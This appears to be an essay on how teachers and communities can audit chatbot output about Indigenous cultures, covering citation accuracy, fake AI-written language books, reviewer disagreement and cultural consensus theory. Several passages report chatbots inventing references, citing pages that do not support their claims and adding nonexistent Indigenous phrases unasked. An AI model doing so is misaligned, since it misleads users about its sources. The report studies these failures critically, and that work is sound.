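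Larger languages have machine-assisted articles too. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 Wikipedia articles for signs of bots or Wikipedia's translation tool. It flagged 41.5 per cent of the Swahili articles, compared with 13.3 per cent overall. A flagged article may still be accurate, since a person may have corrected the translation, and the paper identified bots only by their usernames. But a translated article is not independent of the original, so a reviewer who finds the same claim about a wedding custom in a Swahili article and an English one may have only one source for it.

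Machine-generated text also gets into training data. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a large collection of web text in 101 languages. At least 29.8 per cent of the documents appeared to be machine translations, and another 21.9 per cent were Hebrew mislabelled as Yiddish. A model trained on this collection would learn much of its "Yiddish" from machine translations or Hebrew.

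All this weakens the one useful result in the invented example, that a claim with a source was 75 per cent likely to be true. That figure assumed that a search found sources for only 5 per cent of false claims. If AI-written pages raised this to 15 per cent, the same as for true claims, finding a source would leave the probability at 50 per cent. At 25 per cent, a claim with a source would be only about 38 per cent likely to be true, less likely than a claim without one. These rates are invented, but a rise in sources for false claims is realistic for a small language, because a few dozen fake books can make up a noticeable share of everything on sale.

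One defence is to prefer sources that predate chatbots, though older printed records of a colonised people may rely more heavily on outsiders. Another defence is to find out who wrote the source, the check the Hawaiʻi teachers wanted most.

### Who taught the author

In Zhao and colleagues' study, the teachers' most frequent idea for an auditing tool was checking sources, with 22 mentions, compared with 14 for showing perspectives and 9 for comparing models or outputs. Being able to trust sources and judge their reliability came up 37 times, more than anything else.

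Teachers in Workshop 4 wanted more than a link to a source, so they proposed a tool that would show its genealogy, meaning who wrote it, who taught the author, and who taught that teacher. "You type in [the author's] name, who was their kumu?" one explained, using the Hawaiian word for teacher. Without that information, the participant said, "you wouldn't trust it". Only six people attended this workshop, so many of the 22 mentions may concern ordinary source-checking.

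A reader can use a citation to look up a statement and check whether the chatbot reported it correctly, but needs a source genealogy to see whose understanding the statement represents. If a chatbot accurately quotes two books that explain the same Hawaiian proverb differently, citations can't help a teacher choose between them. A genealogy might show that each author learned the proverb from a respected teacher on a different island, in which case the lesson could include both explanations and name the teachers. It might instead show that one author learned it from a travel guide, which would be a reason to trust that explanation less.

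A genealogy can also show whether two sources are independent. If three authors studied with the same kumu and give the same explanation, their agreement is good evidence of what that kumu taught, but weaker evidence that other Hawaiians understand the proverb the same way.

Judging a claim by who taught the historian is an argument from authority. A self-taught historian can get a date right that a well-taught one gets wrong. The evidence for an event, such as Cook's alleged attempt to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu, matters more than the historian's training. The argument is much stronger for an interpretation, because readers also want to know whether it belongs to a living tradition. Even then, relying on a genealogy of teachers may disadvantage people whose families lost their language and teachers when the authorities suppressed Hawaiian.

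People can also fake a genealogy. Becking reports in *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern* that Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, bought an AI-made book of Ojibwe verbs. Its supposed author, "Noah Whitecloud", claimed to be a lifelong teacher and language advocate. McLeod-Shabogesic says similar books cover other Indigenous languages, with the author's name and community changed to match. A tool that only displayed the author's biography would have made this book look trustworthy. Requiring a named teacher whom somebody could contact would have made the fraud harder.

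Developers also cannot yet reliably trace a chatbot's statement to the text it learned from. Zhao and colleagues suggest retrieving related sources instead, which is feasible. But the genealogy would then describe a source that resembles the output, and the chatbot might have got its version from somewhere else.

### How reliably chatbots cite sources

Many chatbots now search the web and attach links to their statements. A link can fail in several ways: the page may not exist, it may be about something else, or it may not support the statement. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested for each of these. They had 14 models write research reports with citations, using 130 questions on varied topics. A program fetched every cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Some of the results were:

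| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Checking that a link opens is almost useless for verifying a claim. GPT-5.4's links always worked, but the linked pages supported fewer than half of the claims.

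When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 to 58 per cent. A long report with many references may look more thorough than a short answer but be harder to trust.

The figures probably understate the models' accuracy somewhat. The researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences, including some that the page may never have been meant to support. An unsupported claim can also be true. Newer models have since come out, so the exact rates will have changed, but it is still worth opening the page to find the sentence that supports the claim.

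Some links lead nowhere because the model made them up. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten slightly older systems. Depending on the system, between 3 and 13 per cent of links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so the pages had probably never existed. The worst system was a research agent, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report. Across 32 academic fields, the share of dead links, archived or not, ranged from 5.4 per cent in business to 11.4 per cent in theology.

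The archive test can make a real page look invented if the archive never copied it, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the archive's coverage is incomplete and uneven. This may happen more often with a small community's website than with a newspaper's. A reviewer who gets a dead link to such a site should try to contact the community before concluding that the chatbot invented the page.

Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool for checking their own links, which cut dead links to under 1 per cent. The tool checks only that a page exists, so it doesn't catch pages that fail to support the claim.

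There seems to be no comparable measurement for questions about Indigenous cultures. Most tests for false statements of any kind are in English, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the results apply to languages with less text. The closest evidence on obscure subjects comes from medicine. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4o invented 6 per cent of its references on major depression but 28 to 29 per cent on less familiar disorders. The model is old, but a similar gap between well-known and little-known cultures would not be surprising.

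In the Australian tests, besides ChatGPT's invented documentaries, one model kept recommending a well-known book for the lesson on the Second World War. The book was real, but it was about the Stolen Generation, Indigenous children whom Australian authorities took from their families. Without being asked, Microsoft Copilot added phrases in an Indigenous language that did not exist. In Brazil, *Que Brasil a IA conhece?* (Franco, 2026) reports on a study of AI errors about Indigenous peoples in which a chatbot confused an artist with a musician. A careless source check can miss a mistake like that because the reviewer may find a real page about the wrong person.

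Invented references can also appear in genuine papers, where a search will find them. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found them in hundreds of papers at computational linguistics conferences, including a reference to a non-existent article on Indigenous language revitalisation. Somebody who searched for that title might find it in a bibliography and assume the article exists. Invented references often combine a real author with a false title, so the reviewer should look for the article itself and not just the author.

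Including a citation when asking the chatbot whether a claim is true is risky too. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven models on claims with and without citations. Adding a citation, real or invented, increased the average rate of false content in the answers. Invented citations made three of the models more accurate in at least one comparison, but it is still safer to ask about the claim first and mention the source afterwards.

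### Publishing more or keeping control

Many of these difficulties would shrink if communities put more of their knowledge online. In the invented example, suppose new archives raised the share of true claims that have a source from 15 to 60 per cent, while the share for false claims stayed at 5 per cent. The probability that a claim without a source is true would then fall from 47 to about 30 per cent, and a claim with a source would be about 92 per cent likely to be true. But anyone who wanted to misuse the archives could also access them.

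The immersion teachers kept their lessons offline because they feared that people would criticise or misuse them. They mentioned online figures who are "totally anti-Hawaiian" and who turn Hawaiian culture against Hawaiians. Zhao and colleagues connect this fear with a wider concern that companies will take Indigenous material to train AI and return nothing to the people it came from. Data sovereignty is a community's right to decide who holds and uses its knowledge and records.

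The best-known statement of what this requires is the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. The name stands for four principles, which would apply to an archive of recorded moʻolelo roughly as follows:

- **Collective benefit:** the archive should benefit the community the stories come from.
- **Authority to control:** the community should decide who may use the recordings and for what.
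- **Responsibility:** people who use them should be able to show how their work supports the community.
- **Ethics:** the community's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, from recording to later reuse.

The Alliance meant these principles to complement an earlier set called FAIR, which asks researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An archive that anyone can download and reuse could meet the FAIR principles and still leave the community with no authority over its own stories.

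There are serious arguments for openness, including from people in Indigenous communities. A man who spoke to APTN News about the Plains Cree books wanted more language teaching online because so many people now live in cities and towns, away from their communities. A learner who can't find a good book is also more likely to buy a fake one. If the only material online comes from outsiders, chatbots will keep using it.

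Openly published material needs people to look after it. Greenlandic Wikipedia was open to everybody, but it filled with nonsense because almost nobody maintained it. Publication is also hard to reverse, since a community that takes down a web page can't easily remove its contents from a model that a company has already trained on them.

A community could publish a catalogue of what material exists and whom to ask about it, without publishing the material itself. People searching for sources would then know whom to contact, though even a catalogue could reveal too much about sacred knowledge. Zhao and colleagues propose keeping reference sources on local computers and sharing them only with a trusted community. They acknowledge that collecting and maintaining the sources would take a lot of work, and that someone would have to decide who may add to them.

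Making audits easier is a weak reason to publish something a community wants to keep private. A teacher who can't verify a detail in a worksheet can nearly always leave it out.

### Starting from material that people have already checked

Teachers can avoid much of this work by choosing a reliable resource before they open a chatbot. Alterator and colleagues recommend this for teachers in Australia, where the national curriculum requires them to cover Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander histories and cultures. They suggest two existing tools for selecting resources, YARNS and the AIATSIS Guide (named after the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies). Indigenous authors wrote or helped to write both. The tools prompt teachers to ask who wrote a resource, whether it credits the people whose knowledge it contains, how it treats sensitive matters and how it represents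 people.

When Alterator and colleagues applied these questions to outputs from ChatGPT and Copilot, both chatbots consistently failed, partly because they did not credit anybody for the knowledge. The article does not give the number of outputs or a failure rate, and newer versions may do better. But the advice doesn't depend on the exact rate, because the teachers who feel least sure of the subject have the most reason to ask a chatbot for help and are the least able to spot its mistakes. A resource with a named Indigenous author gives them somebody to trust or question.

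A school librarian in Hawaiʻi already works in this way, using a few databases that Hawaiians made and own. These databases are slow to search, which is partly why a chatbot is appealing. A teacher could take a story from such a database and ask a chatbot only to write comprehension questions about it. The teacher could then check every question against the story, which would serve as the reference answer. But pasting the story into a chatbot gives it to a technology company, so the teacher should first ask whether the database's owners allow that.

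## Who notices a problem and why reviewers disagree

A teacher usually looks for a source only after suspecting that something is wrong, and the teachers in Hawaiʻi did not all suspect the same things. The four teachers in Workshop 2 said they had never heard of an ʻohe kāpala, the bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, when Zhao and colleagues showed them their misleading picture of one. A Native Hawaiian teacher in Workshop 4 said of the same set of outputs, "No, we're not doing that; we're culturally grounded," but expected many new colleagues from the mainland to use the outputs "without thinking twice".

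The prediction is plausible because many teachers in Hawaiʻi have moved there recently, but the study did not test it. Workshop 2 shows only that four teachers did not know the object. They might still have looked it up before putting the picture on a worksheet.

The teachers also disagreed about the pineapple puzzle. Most of the 22 found it offensive, but some in Workshop 2 said that they "don't see it being biased". Zhao and colleagues do not report the defenders' reasons. The teachers who didn't know the stamp may also not have known enough to see the problem with the pineapples, although people in that workshop did notice that a chatbot used Hawaiian phrases nobody would put in a letter, that a generated classroom looked old-fashioned, and that all the children in it seemed to be Polynesian. The defenders may instead have known what happened on the plantations and still thought that a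 puzzle about picking fruit was harmless.

### Knowing that bias exists

Many people know that AI can be biased but may not recognise a biased output. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) asked 1,906 Italian-speaking adults to rate their agreement with statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Average agreement was 0.89 for being aware that language technologies can reproduce biases and stereotypes, but only 0.27 for being able to recognise the technologies' errors.

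The gap does not measure how much bias people miss, because both figures are self-reported, and one concerns bias while the other concerns errors of any kind. People may also find it easier to agree that a technology has faults than to praise their own skill. Savoldi and colleagues cite earlier research in which women rated their technological ability lower than men did, though the difference did not always match their performance. The respondents were volunteers, and 69 per cent had degrees, so the general public might rate their own skill even lower.

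When asked about their experience, 39.5 per cent of the chatbot users said they had met errors or biased examples, and 24.3 per cent were unsure. Among the 334 who described what they had seen, 100 mentioned invented facts, 55 gender or racial bias, and only 11 cultural sameness, such as "anglocentric" answers. Cultural sameness may be rarer than invented facts, but it may also be harder to notice.

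*Teachers' Awareness of Biases in AI* (2026) asked 120 Israeli schoolteachers about cultural bias. Their average awareness score was 2.82, which the researchers call moderate. Awareness correlated with technology use (0.42) and multicultural competence (0.39). The second correlation might mean that learning about other cultures helps teachers spot bias, but the teachers rated themselves on every measure, and anyone with a high opinion of their own abilities would tend to score well on both competence and awareness. The researchers acknowledge this problem and recommend future studies with classroom tasks that would show what teachers actually do.

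### Noticing bias that researchers planted

To measure whether people notice bias, researchers need to know what bias is present. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) describes three online experiments, with 769 participants in total, on a prototype system for recognising facial expressions. The researchers showed people images from the system's supposed training data. In one version, all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy ones were Black, so a system trained on them could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion.

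Penn State's account of the research, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, reports that most participants noticed no bias. They were more likely to notice bias when the system performed badly, for example by misreading Black people's expressions while reading white people's correctly.

The third experiment had equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to identify the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Belonging to a group seems to have made people alert to unfavourable depictions of that group, but not necessarily to bias in general. If the same holds for culture, a Native Hawaiian teacher might quickly notice a demeaning picture of Hawaiians but be no better than others at noticing one of Filipinos.

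The experiments are only indirect evidence about chatbots because participants judged sets of faces, not customs or stories. The researchers also asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, and some participants may have seen the pattern without considering it unfair.

Outsiders can also misjudge what a group would object to. In an experiment reported in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), people predicted the judgements of their own gender more accurately than those of the other. The difference was large when women predicted men's judgements and smaller when men predicted women's. A newcomer who wonders whether Hawaiian families would mind a worksheet has a similar task, but the size of the error could be very different, because most people know far more about the other gender than a newcomer knows about Hawaiian families.

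People who have judged depictions of their own culture also doubt that outsiders can judge them well. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which South Asian participants evaluated AI-generated images. They thought outsiders would mistake harmful stereotypes for accurate portrayals, though plain errors took less cultural knowledge to recognise. These are opinions rather than test results, and insiders may overrate their own importance. But the participants also doubted their own ability to judge other cultures. One said that if asked to evaluate Africa, "I already have a bias[ed view] of Africa".

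No experiment seems to have given insiders and outsiders the same cultural outputs, with known faults, and counted how many faults each group found. *JuICE*, the four-country study of chatbot answers, recruited only people who knew the culture, as did Bhagat and colleagues in India. A proper comparison would also need passages without faults, because a reviewer who marks every sentence will catch every fault.

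### Doubting oneself and blaming the prompt

Zhao and colleagues recorded low confidence in identifying bias as one difficulty, but they also write that participants felt confident about identifying it and worried more about their students, who "are just believing whatever they see". These findings may come from different teachers. A single teacher could also be sure about pineapples and unsure about a carved stamp, so asking reviewers how confident they are about a particular detail is more useful than asking how confident they are in their judgement generally.

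Some teachers said they did not know how to ask for culturally relevant material. Others wondered whether their own poor prompts had caused the invented or stereotyped content. That worry is reasonable, since rewording the request in Workshop 2 produced a more contemporary picture of fishing. One of the 25 people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of how people perceive chatbots, also said that "vague prompts makes the model rely on assumptions".

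But a vague prompt explains only why the chatbot had to make an assumption, not why it made that one. The prompt for the pineapple puzzle, "a math puzzle for 5th graders in Honolulu, Hawaii", had nothing about fruit or farms in it, so the chatbot could have had Malia count books instead.

A teacher can decide that a chatbot's worksheet is unsuitable without knowing whether the prompt or the chatbot caused the fault, since the pupils will see only the worksheet. The prompt matters more when somebody blames the chatbot, which may only have followed the prompt. Reviewers should therefore see the prompt along with the output, and the teacher who wrote the prompt should report a problem even if it is embarrassing.

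### Why two reviewers reach different verdicts

People from the same place can disagree about bias even when they answer without seeing each other's responses. *HESEIA* (Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) describes a training course for 370 high-school teachers, mostly from in and around Córdoba, Argentina. In one exercise, teachers wrote sentences that differed in a single attribute, such as "A teacher from Buenos Aires is rich" and "A teacher from Buenos Aires is poor". They folded their worksheets to hide their responses and passed them to colleagues, who did the same. When the sheets came back, the teachers saw that people in their own region perceived social biases differently.

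Ivetta and colleagues do not explain why the reviewers disagreed. Such a disagreement could have at least five causes, and more information would resolve it in only some of those cases.

Reviewers sometimes disagree because one knows something the other doesn't, and more information would normally end the disagreement. When Kiden and colleagues had people evaluate generated images of their own countries, some of the Swiss pictures showed Bavarian lederhosen. The only Swiss German in the group consistently gave these pictures lower marks for coherence. The others could look up where lederhosen come from and change their scores, just as the teachers in Workshop 2 could look up the bamboo stamp.

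*JuICE* gives some idea of how often people agree that something is a fault once it is pointed out. One native speaker marked and explained each fault, and another decided whether to keep it. The second speaker agreed with 87 per cent of the faults in Bengali answers for Bangladesh, but only 64 per cent of those in English answers for the United States. The Bengali faults were mostly straightforward language mistakes, while most of the American ones involved matters such as tone or association. Agreement probably depended partly on the kind of fault, since it is easier to prove that a word is wrong than that a tone is.

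Reviewers who know the same facts can also apply different standards. One may ask whether a depiction is accurate, another whether people would recognise their own lives in it, and another whether it could do harm. The Swiss evaluators considered all the pictures of their country stereotyped but none demeaning. So if one reviewer rejects stereotypes and another rejects only demeaning pictures, they will reach opposite verdicts on the whole set, even if they agree about what each picture shows.

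Stating their standards would help these two reviewers, but more facts about Switzerland would not. They might find that they agree on both questions and had each been answering a different one. They could still disagree about which standard a worksheet has to meet, which depends on what they value. An interviewee in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* said of bias, "unfair to me may be fair to you". That is a reasonable point about standards, but it doesn't answer a factual objection, such as that lederhosen are Bavarian.

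In other cases, reviewers disagree about whose culture the output should show. An evaluator of the Nigerian pictures complained that none showed "a typical Igbo breakfast". The Igbo are one of many peoples in Nigeria, and a Hausa reader might expect a different meal. Checking the prompt would settle the matter if the user had asked for an Igbo breakfast. But if the prompt said only "Nigerian", facts about food wouldn't determine which people the picture should represent, so the user would have to choose or ask for several pictures. The pictures of a classroom in Hawaiʻi raise the same problem, because the right mix of children depends on whether the picture should represent the islands or Native Hawaiians.

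Reviewers may also disagree because they have different uses in mind for a text. In the Argentine project, students in a biology class wrote "Poor people pollute more" as an example of a stereotype, for a lesson on bias in AI. The same sentence would be prejudice if it appeared as fact on a biology handout. Teachers in Hawaiʻi similarly wanted a way for pupils to flag a suspicious passage and choose the type of bias. The pineapple puzzle would suit that exercise well.

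Telling a reviewer the intended use will usually end such a disagreement, but some material may be unsuitable even as an example. The Argentine course excluded overtly offensive sentences for this reason. The disagreement can also return if a colleague finds the worksheet in a shared folder and uses it without the lesson that explained it.

Finally, reviewers may disagree through carelessness or chance. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), four online workers rated each AI-written dialogue. The average ratings were all above the middle of the scale, but the workers agreed about individual dialogues hardly more than they would have by chance. Some may have rushed, or the dialogues may have been too similar in quality to tell apart reliably.

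More information about the subject would not solve either problem. A better test is to show each reviewer the same output again after a few weeks. If a reviewer's verdict changes and they can't say why, the first verdict was probably close to a guess. If both reviewers repeat their verdicts and reasons, carelessness is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

### The argument over the pineapples

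Changing the puzzle's total from 28 to 29 would fix its arithmetic by giving whole numbers (5 for Kai, 10 for Leilani and 14 for Malia), but the teachers would still disagree about the fruit.

A defender of the corrected puzzle could argue that pineapple farming is part of Hawaiʻi's history. The fruit still grows there, children in Honolulu know what it is, and some may have grandparents who worked in the fields. Avoiding every mention of pineapples would leave those families out. The exercise is also about algebra. A puzzle about apples in Washington State doesn't have to discuss who owned the orchards, and it would be odd to demand more of a puzzle about pineapples.

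Critics of the puzzle start from some of the same facts. The plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, so a cheerful outing to a pineapple farm is not a neutral scene for everybody. The puzzle gives the children Hawaiian names and has them pick the fruit for fun, without any hint of that history. Pineapples' place in Hawaiʻi's past is therefore a better argument for a lesson on the plantations than for this puzzle. Critics can also object that the fruit is a visitor's image of Hawaiʻi that keeps turning up in AI outputs.

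The two sides disagree about whether the pineapples in a maths puzzle depict Hawaiʻi at all, even if they agree about farming, history and what visitors think. If the pineapples are just objects to count, their history is irrelevant, but if they are meant to represent the place, reviewers can fairly ask whether they represent it well and what associations they bring.

On this premise the critics have the better argument. The user asked for a puzzle for children in Honolulu, and the chatbot wrote one about a farm outside the city. Apart from the names, only the farm and its fruit make the puzzle local. The comparison with apples is also weaker than it looks. American children see their country in many other exercises, but much of the material that teachers in Hawaiʻi receive assumes life on the mainland, so the choice of detail matters more when a puzzle does mention the islands.

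This supports calling the puzzle superficial but not necessarily offensive, since two people can agree that the pineapples represent Hawaiʻi and still feel differently about them. Learning more history might change the mind of a defender who had never heard of the plantations' role, but not one who already knows it and thinks a children's puzzle can mention the fruit without endorsing that history.

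### Whether members' judgements should count for more

Zhao and colleagues argue that differences in cultural knowledge should affect whose judgements carry weight in an audit. Suppose ten teachers vote on the picture of the ʻohe kāpala, and only two know what the stamp looks like. If the other eight see nothing wrong, a simple majority will approve a false picture. Their eight votes don't show that the picture is right, because none of them could have recognised the error.

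Outsiders may also all make the same mistake. A teacher in Workshop 1 said a generated image of a classroom was "definitely not a picture of a Hawaiian classroom", but thought somebody in Kansas who had never been to Hawaiʻi might accept it. If people in Kansas have all learned about Hawaiʻi from the same films and advertisements, asking more of them won't correct the mistake.

Hawaiians also bear the consequences of mistakes. A Hawaiian child may have to sit through a lesson that misrepresents their family, while a reviewer in Kansas loses nothing by approving it. This gives Hawaiians a claim to be heard even on questions where they have no special knowledge, such as whether a doubtful picture is worth the risk.

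Members of a culture differ from one another. Bhagat and colleagues designed their study around the fact that weddings and festivals in India vary with region, religion and other parts of a person's identity. They also acknowledge that one participant might call something inaccurate while another interprets it differently. For example, a story about a Tamil wedding could look wrong to an Indian reader from Punjab.

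Reviewers from the same town can notice different problems if their religious backgrounds differ. A reader in *JuICE* objected to an Indonesian text that treated "religious activities" and an Islamic study gathering as the same thing, because this assumed the students were Muslim. Indonesia officially recognises six religions, but a reader who had only attended school with other Muslims might not have noticed the assumption.

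Class also divides people. Argentine students wrote down the stereotype that cuarteto cordobés, a popular style of dance music from Córdoba, "is for uneducated people". Such a stereotype can circulate in Córdoba itself, so asking someone from there to check a text about cuarteto would not guarantee a fair view of its listeners.

Recruiters can also unintentionally choose reviewers who represent only a small part of a culture. In *JuICE*, eight of the ten South Korean annotators were 24 or younger, and none were over 34. Of the 14 from Bangladesh, 13 were men. Reviewers like these could be excellent judges of a story about university life but know little about what the older women in a family do before a wedding. The researchers warn that their data may overrepresent the faults that younger and more educated people notice.

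People can also belong to a culture without being experts on it. In the South Asian workshops, many participants shared norms and knowledge that had been new to them before the sessions. Growing up in a culture teaches people a lot about ordinary life, so it makes sense for Bhagat and colleagues to rely on lived experience when judging stories about school and breakfast. Lived experience is a less reliable guide to an eighteenth-century ceremony or the grammar of a language that a person's grandparents had to stop speaking.

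According to Zhao and colleagues, students in Hawaiʻi learn to make ʻohe kāpala (bamboo stamps) in art courses. A Native Hawaiian teacher who grew up on the mainland may never have seen one, while a Filipino pupil at the same school may have carved one. In that case, the pupil's judgement about what the stamp looks like should count for more than the teacher's.

Questions about offence differ from questions of fact. If several Hawaiian teachers find the pineapple puzzle offensive and another does not, the disagreement shows that "Hawaiians find this offensive" is too sweeping, but not that the offended teachers are mistaken about their own reaction. If several teachers think the stamp is a drum, a teacher who has carved such a stamp can show that they are wrong. Giving members' judgments the same weight on both kinds of question would ignore this difference.

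Giving community members more weight can also give them more work. If 40 teachers at a school each made three worksheets a week with a chatbot, and only two colleagues knew enough to check them, those two would each spend ten hours a week checking, at ten minutes per worksheet. People with the most relevant knowledge may also be the most tired of explaining it. Zhao and colleagues warn against letting the responsibility fall disproportionately on marginalised members of the community.

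There is a good case for giving members of a culture priority on how their community is portrayed and what hurts it, and for giving people with specific knowledge priority on specific facts, whatever their background. Both groups should give a reason when they can, because a reason such as "the lederhosen are Bavarian" lets a colleague check the claim and recognise similar mistakes without help. Outsiders can do the rest of the work, such as looking up objects, opening cited pages and checking that the children in a puzzle pick a whole number of pineapples.

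## Combining judgements without an answer key

Giving more weight to people who know a culture is simple when it is clear who they are. But a school may have nine opinions on a batch of worksheets and no way to test the people who gave them. Anthropologists faced this problem long before chatbots and developed a way to estimate both the right answers and each person's knowledge from the pattern of agreement alone. The method works well when people belong to the same culture, but its estimates can be badly wrong if most of them make the same mistake.

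### Reading an agreement score

Most studies start by measuring how closely reviewers agree. For scores on a scale, a common measure is the intraclass correlation. Scores vary partly because some stories are better than others and partly because reviewers score the same story differently. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from differences between the stories. It is 1 if reviewers always give the same story the same score, and close to 0 if the score depends almost entirely on the reviewer.

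For the AI-written stories in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, the intraclass correlation was 0.81 among the Hausa representatives, 0.60 to 0.63 among the Luo, AmaXhosa and Kikuyu, and 0.33 among the Xichangana. The researchers call these levels good, moderate and poor. The figures measure the reliability of one person's score, and an average of several people's scores is more reliable. If the intraclass correlation is 0.60 for single scores, it is about 0.82 for the average of three people's scores.

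Despite the 0.33, the Xichangana representatives agreed that the stories were poor, though they differed over how poor. Their scores clustered around a low average of 24.5 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 4.5. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 95 per cent of them would lie between 15.5 and 33.5.

The intraclass correlation can be low even when reviewers agree that all the stories are bad, because it depends on how much the stories differ. In an invented example, reviewers' scores for the same story have a standard deviation of 6 points. If the stories' quality has a standard deviation of 18 points, the intraclass correlation is 18² / (18² + 6²), or 0.90. If the stories are all about equally bad, with a standard deviation of 4, it is 4² / (4² + 6²), or 0.31. The reviewers are equally consistent in both cases, so anyone who sees a low value should look at the scores before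 concluding that the reviewers are inconsistent.

An agreement score also leaves out why people disagree. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of whether chatbot answers suit Arabic culture, examined the 50 answers with the most disputed ratings. One was a reply to a parent who asked at what age to let a daughter live with her boyfriend. Three people rated it 1, 1 and 5 out of 5. The researchers attributed the disagreement to a mistake, because one of the ratings did not match the reason the rater had written beside it. Averaging the ratings would have given 2.3 and hidden the mistake. The researchers could catch it only because they had collected reasons along with the ratings.

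### When a majority is likely to be right

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to go with the majority, but adding reviewers helps only if they are more often right than wrong. If nine people judge a statement independently, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 27 per cent of the time, and with 25 such people the figure falls to 15 per cent.

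On many questions about culture, as with the picture of the ʻohe kāpala, most available reviewers may be wrong more often than right. A school then needs a way to identify the few who know the answer.

### Estimating who knows the answers

*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) sets out a method now known as cultural consensus theory. An anthropologist in an unfamiliar place knows neither the answers to the questions nor which people are well informed. The theory estimates both at once, on the principle that people who know a subject agree with one another more than people who are guessing.

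One of their examples comes from the anthropologist Boster, who led Aguaruna people through gardens in the Amazon and asked what kind of manioc each plant was. Boster concluded that people who agreed more with others knew more about manioc. The same people also gave more consistent answers when Boster tested them again, which random guessers would not do. Women turned out to know more than men.

The theory makes three assumptions. First, each question has the same correct answer for everyone in the group. Second, people answer independently, so they agree only because they know the same things or happen to make the same guess. Third, a given person is as likely to know the answer to one question as to any other. The third assumption is strong, since a teacher may know all about kalo and nothing about bamboo stamps. The questions should therefore come from a single subject. Romney and colleagues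 found that the method still worked well when this assumption was only roughly true.

A person's competence, *D*, is the probability that they know the answer to a question. If they don't know the answer to a true-or-false question, they guess and are right half the time. Their overall chance of being right is therefore *D* + (1 − *D*)/2, or (1 + *D*)/2.

Two people give the same answer to a true-or-false question if both are right or both are wrong. If their competences are *D*₁ and *D*₂, the probability of a match, *m*, is:

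*m* = (1 + *D*₁)(1 + *D*₂)/4 + (1 − *D*₁)(1 − *D*₂)/4

Multiplying out the brackets gives *m* = (1 + *D*₁*D*₂)/2, and so:

2*m* − 1 = *D*₁*D*₂

The left side depends only on the match rate, which anyone can calculate without knowing any correct answers. It equals 0 for two people who guess every answer, because they match half the time, and 1 for two people who know every answer, because they always match.

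### Three reviewers and 200 statements

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each judge 200 statements about Hawaiian crafts as true or false. Their match rates are enough to work out how much each of them knows:

| Pair | Matching answers | Match rate | Twice the match rate, minus one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 172 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Ana and Cal | 127 | 0.635 | 0.27 |
| Ben and Cal | 124 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

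Each number in the last column is the product of two competences. Multiplying Ana and Ben's number by Ana and Cal's, then dividing by Ben and Cal's, gives the square of Ana's competence, 0.72 × 0.27 / 0.24 = 0.81. Ana's competence is therefore 0.9, Ben's is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and Cal's is 0.27 / 0.9 = 0.3.

These competences determine how much each vote should count. Ana is right 95 per cent of the time and wrong 5 per cent. If the statement was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, a vote of "true" from Ana makes the odds 19 to 1 that it is true. The same vote from Ben makes the odds 9 to 1, and from Cal only about 1.9 to 1. Combining the votes means multiplying the odds on each side and comparing the two products.

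If Ana says "true" while Ben and Cal say "false", the odds that the statement is true are 19 to about 16.7 (9 × 1.86). That is a probability of 53 per cent, even though the majority said "false". If two more people as uninformed as Cal join the group and only Ana and Ben say "true", the majority answer is still "false", but the weighted odds are about 27 to 1 that the statement is true.

With more than three people, there are more pairs than competences, so the equations rarely have an exact solution. A program then finds the competences that best fit all the match rates.

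Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers by giving 41 students 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. The competences estimated from the matches correlated 0.93 with the students' actual scores, adjusted for guessing. The method also recovered 39 of the 40 answers. With only four students, two of them poorly informed, it recovered 37. These four split evenly on ten questions, so a majority vote could not have decided them, but the weighted vote got seven right.

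Combining all 41 students' votes produced only one wrong answer, which concerned the film *Spartacus*. Most students agreed that its star's last name was Burton, but the star was Kirk Douglas. Romney and colleagues acknowledge that they can never completely prevent such errors. This one did little harm because the students knew enough about everything else, but shared false beliefs about the whole subject would matter far more.

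### A room full of newcomers

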